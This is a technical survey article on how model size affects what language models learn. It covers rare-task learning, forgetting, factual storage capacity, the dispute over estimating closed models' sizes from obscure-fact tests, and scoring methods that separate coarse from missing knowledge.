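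The order of learning depended on the strength of each feature as well as the frequency of its task. In another version, the rarer tasks were also more complex, meaning their strength was spread over more features. The third feature of the most complex task was then strong enough that networks learned it before some of the weaker features of more common tasks.

Most of these runs lasted 100,000 steps. Runs at six widths between 8 and 256 continued to a million steps, to test whether the networks needed more time. Performance on tasks that didn't fit stayed near the baseline throughout, with no sign of slow improvement. This is better evidence than the scaling law that small models never learn some things, although it comes from a much simpler system.

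This network is too simple for superposition, in which features overlap. Superposition works when features seldom occur together and the network can filter out the interference between them. Here, every input has some value along every direction and a linear network cannot filter interference out, so overlap would only cause errors. A language model might store a low-utility feature imprecisely, whereas this network drops it completely. The sharp cut-off is therefore partly a result of the setup.

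### Learning and forgetting

The utility rule describes the outcome of training. Huang and colleagues also explain how a narrow network fails to learn a rare task despite continued training on examples of it.

Their smallest illustration has two tasks, one common and one rare, and a network with a single neuron. The two tasks' features are at right angles, and the neuron's weights point at an angle θ from the common task's feature towards the rare task's. The loss is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare one, so turning the weights to reduce one loss increases the other.

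A training step on the rare task increases θ by roughly η sin(2θ), where η is a small number that sets the size of each step. A step on the common task decreases it by the same amount. When θ is small, sin(2θ) is about 2θ, so G consecutive steps on the common task leave

θ_G ≈ θ_0 × e^(−2ηG),

where θ_0 is the angle just after the last rare example. If η is 0.01, about 14% of the progress remains after 100 common steps and practically nothing after 1,000. The network has to start again each time the rare task returns. With two neurons, one can specialise in each task, and the network learns both.

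In wider networks, the same competition depends on how much of the common tasks remains unlearned, because the gradient comes only from errors the network still makes. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining error. Once a wide enough network has nearly mastered the common tasks, they hardly change its parameters, so what it learns from a rare example can survive.

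A network keeps a rare feature if that feature has greater utility than the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep. In the two-task example, the weakest common feature at width 2 has a utility of 0.213, so it displaces the rare feature, which has a utility of 0.15. At width 3, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.094, so the network keeps the rare feature.

To test whether forgetting matters separately from frequency, the researchers withheld a rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so the task made up the same share of the data however long the gap. They measured how much of the task the network's internal state captured, on a scale from 0 (the amount a random network of the same width captures) to 1 (all of it).

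In narrow networks, the measure rose when a batch of examples arrived and fell back to nearly zero before the next batch. Wide networks kept enough from each batch to build on it with the next. Longer gaps between batches reduced the final result at every width, but far more in narrow networks. In a version with tasks of varying complexity, some medium-width networks learned the rare task only when the gaps were short. Those networks had enough capacity to learn it, so forgetting must have prevented them from doing so when the gaps were long.

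Whether a small model seems to have some knowledge can therefore depend on which checkpoint is tested. The model might have a weak grasp of the task just after training on a batch of rare examples and lose it within a few hundred steps.

### Rare tasks in language models

The same researchers then looked for these effects in OLMo, an openly documented language model design. They trained versions with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The versions differed mainly in width, which rose with size from 64 to 4,096.

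The researchers inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and must predict one of two other tokens, depending on whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the example "address analyze pony", "pony" stands for "true". In the modular addition task, the model must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two values, starting again from 0 after 99, so 64 and 50 give 14.

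Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half appeared in training and the other half served as a test, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the rule. The most common setting had roughly 1,000 examples in each training batch, and the rarest had one example in every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, each training pair appeared about once in the rarest setting.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they also succeeded on the test pairs. On modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only later learns the rule. Spreading the examples evenly also helped. A model given 100 examples together every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the task than one given a single example in every batch.

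Comparing models with the same general ability helps to tell whether a small model is undertrained or too small. The researchers plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text. When each batch had 10 to 100 examples, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, which suggests that the larger ones were only learning faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models followed the curve at first, but one after another they left it as their loss on the task stopped improving. After that, a larger model with the same loss on web text was better at the task.

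This is the study's most direct evidence that total loss can hide a difference in what models have learned. It is weaker evidence that the difference is permanent, because a loss that stays level to the end of one training run could still fall later. However, the smaller models seem unlikely to be simply undertrained. The 20-million-parameter model sees over 7,000 tokens per parameter in a run of 210 billion tokens, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

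Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the smaller models lacked the tasks altogether or had learned them coarsely, because coarse knowledge is much more useful for comparison than for modular addition. Suppose a model knows only the tens digit of each token's hidden value. It can compare any two tokens with different tens digits, and by guessing on the rest it would be right about 95% of the time. On modular addition, the same knowledge would narrow the answer to 19 values, and the model's best guess would be right only 10% of the time. A model could therefore do well on comparison and fail at addition with the same imprecise knowledge of the values.

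Huang and colleagues also searched the models' activations for the features that each task requires. In one model, they found a single direction in the first layer that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. To confirm that the model used this direction, they swapped its value between inputs, and the model's answer changed as predicted in 96% of cases. For comparison, they then measured how well they could recover the token order from other models' activations.

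The features for modular addition are waves. A model can place the 100 values around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding a number means turning through an angle. Each wave goes around the circle a different number of times as the value runs from 0 to 99. The researchers counted a wave as present in a layer if it accounted for more than twice as much variation as it would if all waves contributed equally.

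On both tasks, larger models and models that had seen more examples represented the features better. The presence of the features was closely associated with accuracy on the test pairs, so larger models had more features and answered more accurately.

But additional waves can also make one answer more precise. Suppose a model scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its position on the circle and the sum's. With one wave that goes round once, the values next to the right answer score 99.8% as high as the right answer does, so a little interference could change the result. If the model adds a wave that goes round 37 times, the best wrong answer scores only 92% as high. The second wave is a new feature that sharpens the answer the first one gave, much like the rare task's second feature in the regression problem.

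### Gradients that interfere

The researchers examined gradients in the 20-million, 300-million and 1-billion-parameter models to find out whether forgetting explained the smaller models' failures. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and looked at the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. As a reference, they used the gradient of the loss over all 10,000 pairs, which gives the direction in which an adjustment would improve the task most. They calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradient of each batch. The similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

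When the task examples appeared, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. Between batches containing these examples, it usually returned to about zero. In the 20-million-parameter model, it fluctuated widely all the time.

The researchers then separated the part of the gradient that came from ordinary text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this part was almost exactly at right angles to the reference direction, with an average similarity of 0.00008 ± 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, and ordinary text continually moved the neurons that the task depended on.

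These figures support the theory but should be read with care. A positive similarity, taken alone, would mean that ordinary text was helping the model learn the task. Huang and colleagues interpret it as random collisions, which fits the large fluctuations better than the positive average. Geometry may also explain part of the contrast between the two models. Random directions are closer to right angles in a larger space, and the 1-billion-parameter model is more than ten times as wide as the 20-million one. If the researchers examined the same number of neurons in each, chance similarities would be about three times as large in the smaller model, even if it had as much spare room.

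That would still be interference, but closer to the superposition theory than to the utility rule. The small model would have trouble with the task because everything it learns disturbs everything else, and a larger model would reduce the disturbance without first having to finish learning the common tasks.

On either explanation, a difference in how much models retain leads to a qualitative difference in what they learn. A larger model keeps somewhat more of what it learned from each rare example. If it keeps enough, this adds up to a rule that also works on new pairs. Huang and colleagues therefore see memorisation as a possible step towards general knowledge, at least for rare tasks.

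### Zero-sum learning

An earlier study found interference between examples throughout ordinary training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and observed that improvement slows abruptly early in training. After the slowdown, the loss is approximately

L(T) ≈ L_d × (t_d/T)^r,

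where T is the number of training steps, t_d is the step at which the slowdown occurs, L_d is the loss at that point, and r is the rate of improvement afterwards. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. For the smallest model, L_d was 4.05 and r was 0.013, so doubling the number of steps reduced the loss by about 0.9%. For the largest, L_d was 3.16 and r was 0.035, and doubling the steps reduced the loss by 2.4%.

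The researchers attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which a model can hardly improve its predictions of some tokens without making others worse. They measure it as

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the sizes of the changes.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.6 on one token and rises by 0.4 on another. The sizes of the changes add up to 1, but the net fall is 0.2, so D, the share of the change that cancels out, is 0.8. During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone made overall improvement ten times slower. The changes on individual tokens also became smaller, but this slowed improvement only by a factor of 1.5. After the slowdown, D was lower in larger models.

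Both studies attribute part of the advantage of size to reduced interference, but they examine different effects of interference. Huang and colleagues follow one rare task and show how a small model can fail to learn it. Mircea and colleagues measure all tokens together, so their results don't show which knowledge a small model loses, or whether that knowledge is mostly rare. A model whose slight improvements on one token keep making it slightly worse at another might still learn everything, but imprecisely.

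Mircea and colleagues found that, averaged over parameters, the gradients of different tokens opposed each other more in larger models. But larger models also had more parameters with relatively little opposition, which may give them more directions in which many tokens can improve together. The researchers note that they analysed gradients at single steps, whereas the cancellation in the loss seems to depend on interactions over many steps.

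Retaining rare examples explains only part of the advantage of size. Most of the larger models' lead at the slowdown was already present after 32 training steps, long before they could have learned much from rare tasks. The researchers trace this early lead mainly to larger gradients at the start of training.

Their formula also shows how hard it is to establish from a finite training run that a gap is permanent. Its simplified form sets no lower limit on loss, so the 14-million-parameter model would eventually reach any loss. To match the 472-million-parameter model's final loss of 2.80, it would have to train for about a trillion times as many steps as it took to reach the slowdown. Hoffmann and colleagues' law instead implies that a small enough model would never catch up. No experiment could run long enough to tell these predictions apart, and in practice the small model doesn't catch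 up under either.

### "Never" depends on the training data

In the two-task example, the width-2 network never learns the rare task because the common task's second feature has a higher utility than the rare task's first. But these utilities depend on how often each task appears in the data. If the rare task makes up a fraction π of the data, its first feature has a utility of π and the common task's second feature has a utility of (1 − π)/4, so the rare feature has the higher utility when π is greater than 0.2. Raising the rare task's share from 15% to 21% would therefore let the same network reproduce 61% of the variation in that task instead of none, but the share it reproduces in the common task would drop from 76% to 61%.

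A small model that never learns a task from one mixture of data may learn it from another. In their regression experiments, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that every network could learn in isolation, and they note that further training after the main run can teach small models tasks they missed. A small model lacks the capacity to learn a rare task along with everything else that lowers its training loss more.

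The OLMo results are consistent with this. Small models stopped improving when each batch had one comparison example, but kept pace with larger models when it had ten or more. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a desired task may be more efficient than building a larger model. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* also emphasises this practical alternative. It would work for a few chosen tasks, but not for all rare tasks at once, because increasing the share of some reduces the share of others.

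The evidence from language models so far comes from only two invented tasks, in models with at most 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and they did not test extremely rare tasks. They present their theory as a complement to explanations based on what models can represent and how efficiently they use data.

Both tasks also involve learning a rule. Every example of the comparison task gives some evidence about the order of all 100 tokens, so a model can combine thousands of different examples into one piece of knowledge. A college's founding year is different because examples about other colleges do little to reinforce it. A model that forgets between examples may need to see that fact many more times, and how many such facts it can keep depends on its capacity.

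## Counting facts: how many a model stores and how exactly

Arbitrary facts are the cleanest test of whether a larger model has new knowledge or only greater precision. A model that has learned to add can solve a sum it has never seen, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If a model reliably gives the right dates, it must have stored them. Without stored dates it can only guess among the possible ones, so the baseline is easy to calculate.

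### Knowledge in bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store by training models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. These are all random except the city of work, which follows from the employer.

There are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes log₂(67,200), or 16 bits. Storing one of 300 universities takes 8.2 bits. The other attributes and a choice of pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names appear in the data. For a million people, this adds 7.3 bits per person.

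The total amount stored is

stored bits = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)],

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, and the losses are averages per person in bits. This is the gain over a baseline that treats every possible value as equally likely, added up over everyone. The losses cover only the tokens that state the facts, since predicting a stock phrase such as "was born on" takes no knowledge of the person. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from some minor terms, a model needs at least this much storage to predict the facts this well.

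They trained models based on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The ratio hardly depended on whether a model was deep or wide. If the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models recalled it almost perfectly. With some further training, the models could also answer direct questions about it, such as when someone was born.

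At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But that comparison extrapolates from models at most a fourteenth of the size and relies on a rough guess about how much knowledge 20 billion words contain. *How much do language models memorize?* used a different method and, as Li notes, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter rather than 2.

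### How facts are gained and lost in training

A model reaches 2 bits per parameter only when training repeats each fact many times. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced exposures to each fact from 1,000 to 100, the best ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is any statement of the fact, so a single pass through a large collection of web text might include a million exposures to a famous fact and only one to an obscure fact.

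Other text in the training data can reduce the ratio much further. In one experiment, the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every token of useful biography. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored somewhat less than models that saw each fact 100 times without junk. Two bits per parameter is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a typical value for a model trained on the web.

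Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The models had the same number of parameters and saw the same facts equally often, so a lack of space can't explain most of the loss. The result resembles small models' failure to retain rare tasks.

Size also affects how well a model learns from each piece of text. According to Li, *How do large language models acquire factual knowledge during pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this process, found that 7-billion-parameter models acquired facts significantly more effectively than 1-billion-parameter models. Faster learning is a difference of degree, though Li calls the difference qualitative. It would lead to a qualitative difference only if the smaller model forgot a fact between exposures and the larger one didn't.

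A model can also lose facts after its main training. Li cites *Continual memorization of factoids in language models* (2025) as evidence that models retain isolated facts less well after each stage of fine-tuning. A model of any size may therefore fail a question about a fact it once stored.

### Does an overloaded model drop facts or blur them?

If a model has to learn twice as many bits as it can store, it might learn half the facts exactly and ignore the rest, or learn all of them imprecisely. Allen-Zhu and Li's measure doesn't distinguish these cases, because it uses only the average loss. Here are three ways a model could learn half of the 47.6 bits per person.

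| What the model has learned | Average attribute loss | Names the right university |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about half the people and nothing about the others | 23.8 bits | 50% |
| Everyone's birth date and birth city, but nothing else | 23.9 bits | 0.3% |
| Half the bits of every attribute, for everyone | 23.8 bits | 6% |

In the last case, the model has narrowed each person's university from 300 possibilities to about 17. A larger model that stored everything would be more precise than this one. It would store facts about more people than the model in the first row, and more kinds of fact about the same people than the model in the second row. But all three smaller models store nearly the same number of bits per parameter.

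Recall is near-perfect below 1.8 bits per parameter, which shows that these models store facts precisely when they have enough capacity. Above that point, the plateau at about 2 bits shows how much they store, but not which of the three patterns they follow. Identifying the pattern would require the losses on individual people and attributes.

The theories discussed earlier give little guidance here. In the quantization model, a network that runs out of capacity leaves out the rarest pieces of knowledge. But every person appears equally often in the main biography experiments, so even if a model did drop whole people, frequency would not determine which ones.

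### Fourteen hundred questions in seven tiers

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, applies the idea of limited storage to real models. If a fact takes up space and can't be derived, the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate roughly how many parameters it has. Li wanted to use this count to estimate model sizes that developers don't disclose.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly for the easiest tiers. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask what a particular computer scientist works on. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test. One first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, one in the fifth tier asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and one in the seventh asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).

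Six reference models determined the tiers. Five are openly available and range from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and the sixth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. A question belongs to the fifth tier, for example, if the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 answers it correctly but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 does not. None of the six models could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

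Li removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, as well as questions about machine learning researchers, who appear unusually often in training data. He reworded some questions to specify the place or institution. He also dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. He took this as a sign that the questions were ambiguous.

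This last filter may have discarded some clear questions about facts that the smaller model stored and the larger one did not. The test is therefore not a fair check of whether larger models store every fact that smaller ones do.

In the April version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model that named a researcher's field without any supporting detail got half a point. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across tiers. For 89 open models with known sizes, the best-fitting line was

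score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about 0.15 to the score. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in scores.

The line can also be used in reverse to estimate a model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.718, which gives a log₁₀(N) of (0.718 − 0.132)/0.147, or 3.99, so its estimated N is about 9,700 billion. That is six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line.

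### The dispute over the estimates

Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reproduced Li's results in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found two serious problems.

The first was a minimum score of zero, which Li's code applied to each tier even though his paper said tier scores could be negative. A model that guesses on all 200 questions in a tier and gets 10 right should score (10 − 190)/200 = −0.9, but the code gave it 0. This mostly helped small models, which guess more and refuse less. Without the minimum, the average score fell from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models below 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion.

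Removing the minimum lowers the small models' scores and makes the line steeper, which changes the estimates for the largest models. An extra 0.1 points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 on the original line, but by only 2.3 without the minimum.

The second problem was the quality of the questions, especially the hardest ones. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 86 of the 345 questions about researchers and 45 of the 557 from Wikidata because the name in the question could refer to more than one person or thing. For example, one question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

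Some reference answers were wrong or doubtful. The answer for the highest peak in Bangladesh was out of date, and Dan Suciu's field was listed as programming languages even though his most cited work is on databases. Such errors tend to collect in the hardest tiers, because models that answer these questions correctly are marked wrong, which makes it look as though no model knows the answer. When Li corrected a few answers in his own earlier audit, those questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth.

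After addressing both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. They presented the change in the estimate as evidence that the method was too sensitive to arbitrary choices, and did not claim that the new figure was the model's real size. They still thought the underlying idea was sound.

Li replied in the comments on their post that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and he accepted the criticisms. The estimates he listed for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of reference models. He concluded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

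Another commenter questioned the correction, arguing that any scoring rule is arbitrary and that removing the minimum worsened the line's fit to models of known size. The share of variation the line explained fell from 92% to 82%. But a better fit to known models doesn't guarantee better estimates for much larger ones. In Li's list, some rules that fit the known models about equally well gave very different sizes for the closed ones.

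Li's revised version does not penalize wrong answers, so the minimum no longer matters, and it removes 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. The new line is fitted to 93 open models and accounts for 91% of the variation. The table gives estimates in trillions of parameters, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets.

| Model | Li, April 2026 | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15) |
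| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12) | 1.3 (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

Li acknowledges that even the revised intervals understate the uncertainty for the largest models, because the line is fitted to hardly any open models above a trillion parameters. The estimates also depend on how often a model guesses. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 2 points almost triples the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, which often refuses to answer, and nearly halves the estimate for GPT-4.1, which usually guesses.

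The trend among open models matters more to the question of what larger models learn than the exact sizes of closed models do, and that trend still held after the criticism. Benjamin and Lawrence found that scores rose by about 0.15 for each tenfold increase in size in every reasonable subset of the models they tried.

Li's revised figures also confirmed that newer models of a given size did no better than older ones. The estimated improvement was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but on a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month.

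This is some indirect evidence that small models are too small to store these facts, not just undertrained. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so if more training were enough, recent small models should know more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But the extra text may contain few statements of such facts, and newer models may refuse more questions, either of which could also explain the lack of improvement.

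### What a tier that only large models can answer shows

Li assigned a question to the fifth tier precisely when one large model answered it and a smaller one did not. If every model above a trillion parameters answered the fifth-tier questions and every smaller model failed, this method of assignment would explain part of the gap. To show that the larger models have learned facts the smaller ones lack, the test would need to find the same gap in models that Li did not use to assign the tiers.

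Even then, the result would show only that the smaller models couldn't give the exact answer. An answer of 1812 for the year Eliot was founded gets no more credit than 1650, so approximate knowledge can look like no knowledge, as it did in the founding-years example. Distinguishing the two requires giving partial credit for close answers or measuring the probability the model assigns to the right one.

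Li's results hint at partial knowledge. For well-known institutions and places, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that many texts mention a famous bridge but few say when it opened. A model might therefore know a good deal about the bridge and lack only the year. Its knowledge of the bridge would then be partial, even though the year, counted as a separate fact, may be entirely absent.

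Models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have stored. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 16.5% of the sixth-tier questions right when it answered directly and 46.4% with extended reasoning. Reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never stored, so unless many of the extra correct answers were lucky guesses or inferences, the model must have had information that it didn't use when answering directly. This gain was unusually large. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised overall accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

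Refusals have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, whereas the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was also 21.5 points lower. Li thinks a greater reluctance to answer explains most of the difference. That is plausible, but refusals alone don't show whether the newer model still has the facts.

### Facts and language

If larger models mainly store more facts, size should matter less for abilities that don't depend on facts. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested this on 23 models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to about 32 billion parameters. The language tests covered vocabulary, grammar and meaning. In one, the model chooses which of two sentences is grammatical, and in another it judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The factual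 tests used trivia questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

Both kinds of score rose with the logarithm of model size, at a slope of 0.059 for facts and 0.029 for language. If the logarithm is natural, which fits the scores, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.14 to the facts score and 0.07 to the language score.

This comparison is less informative than it looks because guessing produces higher scores on the language tests than on the fact tests. Most of the language tests offer two options, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right, but it would get almost no trivia questions right. Rescaling the language scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1 roughly doubles their slope, to about 0.058. The slope for facts would also rise somewhat, because some of the questions about misconceptions are multiple-choice, but the gap would still be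 much smaller than the original figures suggest.

Size accounted for 81% of the variation in the facts scores but only about half of the variation in the language scores, which is a better reason to think that facts depend more on size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.69 on language, close to the 0.71 of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but on facts it scored 0.40 and OLMo 2 scored 0.58. Differences in design or training data can apparently make up for a tenfold difference in size on the language tests, but they did not do so for facts in this pair.

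Collado-Montañez and colleagues also gave the models tests that mostly supply the relevant information in a passage. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored highest on these, ahead of both 32-billion-parameter models. On the tests of stored facts, the larger OLMo 2 beat Gemma 2 by 0.58 to 0.46. Trouble understanding questions is therefore unlikely to explain Gemma 2's lower score on stored facts. But the trivia questions are also marked all-or-nothing, so Gemma 2 may have known some of the missing facts approximately.

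## Evaluations that separate missing answers from inexact ones

To find out how much a model like Gemma 2 knows about the questions it gets wrong, a researcher could measure the probability it assigns to the right answer, accept less specific answers, retrain it with different random seeds, sample many answers to the same question, change the prompt, or fine-tune the model. These methods can reveal coarse knowledge in a small model, but they can also make it appear to know things it doesn't.

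### Scoring the probability of the right answer

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score the answers.

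If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, a model with 60% accuracy per digit is fully correct 8% of the time. At 80% per digit this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25. Giving credit only for fully correct answers therefore makes a steady improvement look steep, and makes the weakest model look almost unable to do the task.

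Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication problems. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. On some multiple-choice tasks, the scores of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, but the jump disappeared under the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared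 difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so lower is better.

The gain over a baseline still separates coarse knowledge from absent knowledge on each question, but chance is often too weak a baseline. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate often gives the first digit. A model that gets both of these right and guesses the middle two digits of a four-digit product will be right 1% of the time. A random four-digit number would be right once in 9,000 tries, so this model beats chance by a factor of 90. Its answers are coarse, but it can't do the carrying that produces the middle digits, so a larger model that can carry has a skill it lacks. The above-chance scores of the small GPT-3 models are therefore good evidence that they had learned something about arithmetic, but not that they had a weak form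 of everything the largest model could do.

A better Brier score can also come from less confident predictions. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the right option on half of a set of two-option questions and 10% on the other half. Its average Brier score is 0.41. A model that always assigns 50% to each option scores 0.25, which is better, although its probabilities don't distinguish right options from wrong ones.

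Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous scoring smooths some jumps but leaves other discontinuities, such as the clusters of successful and unsuccessful training runs described earlier.

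### Accepting less specific answers

Probabilities are hard to use when a question has many acceptable answers. Yona and colleagues instead gave each question a list of correct answers, from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. They started from 12,452 existing questions and had a language model write the less specific answers using short descriptions from Wikidata.

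Their test, GRANOLA, has two scores. Accuracy counts a response as correct if it matches any answer on the list. Informativeness gives the i-th answer a weight of e^(−λ(i−1)), where λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers become vaguer. With λ = 0.69, the town would earn 1 point, the county a half and the country a quarter.

If a larger model names the town where a person was born and a smaller one names only the right county, the smaller model probably knows the birthplace less precisely. If the smaller model names the right country no more often than a predictor that sees only the person's name, it shows no knowledge of the birthplace at any of the listed levels.

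Accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points when the models answered in the usual way, because they tended to name a specific place or person even when they were wrong. The gain rose to nearly 20 points when the models combined several sampled answers into one, or when the prompt told them to be only as specific as their certainty allowed. A test for coarse knowledge therefore has to encourage vaguer answers as well as accept them.

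Encouraging less specific answers can reduce the number of exact ones. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, combining sampled answers raised the share of correct but less specific answers from about 5% to 20%. Wrong answers fell from 50% to roughly 36%, and the model declined to answer 7% of the questions. By subtraction, the share of exact answers fell from about 45% to 37%. Some of the new coarse answers may therefore have replaced exact ones, and the 15-point rise overstates how much hidden coarse knowledge the method found.

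The result also depends on the sampling settings. More random sampling makes the answers disagree more, so what they have in common becomes vaguer. A comparison between two model sizes needs to use several settings. Otherwise, one model may look less precise only because the same setting makes its answers vary more.

Another limitation is that the levels follow the way people classify things. A model may narrow a location to two towns, one in England and one in Canada, but "England or Canada" is not one of the listed answers. The two colleges with similar names raise the same problem. Automatic measures of similarity don't solve it. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, which compares an answer with the most specific correct one. On average, right but vague answers scored 0.28 and wrong answers scored 0.26.

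### Comparing models question by question

A small model's failure on a particular question may also depend on its random seed. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They trained BERT in five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times on each of three tasks, which produced 50 models of each size per task. In the main task, the model labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

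Comparing single models doesn't reliably show what only the larger one knows. In one such comparison, the largest size was right on 7% of the questions that the next size down got wrong, but it was also wrong on 4.5% that the smaller one got right. Two models of the smaller size that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers to about 8% of the questions, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

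To remove this noise, Zhong and colleagues calculated how often the models of each size got each question right. They then formed two control groups, each containing half the small models and half the large ones. Since the groups had the same make-up, any difference between them was due to chance. The researchers subtracted these chance differences from those between model sizes.

The largest models were 10 points more accurate overall than the smallest, but they did worse on at least 4% of the questions. Incorrect labels in the test explain some of this. When one of the researchers checked questions that the smallest models nearly always got right and the largest nearly always got wrong, only 66% had a clearly correct label, compared with 86% of the other questions. But the larger models also did worse on some correctly labeled questions.

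If a small model fails a question in all 50 runs and a large one always succeeds, chance is not a plausible explanation. The small model may lack the knowledge, or its knowledge may be so imprecise that it always ranks the same wrong answer above the right one, as it could rank Washington above Adams. Only the probabilities it assigns to the answers can distinguish these two cases.

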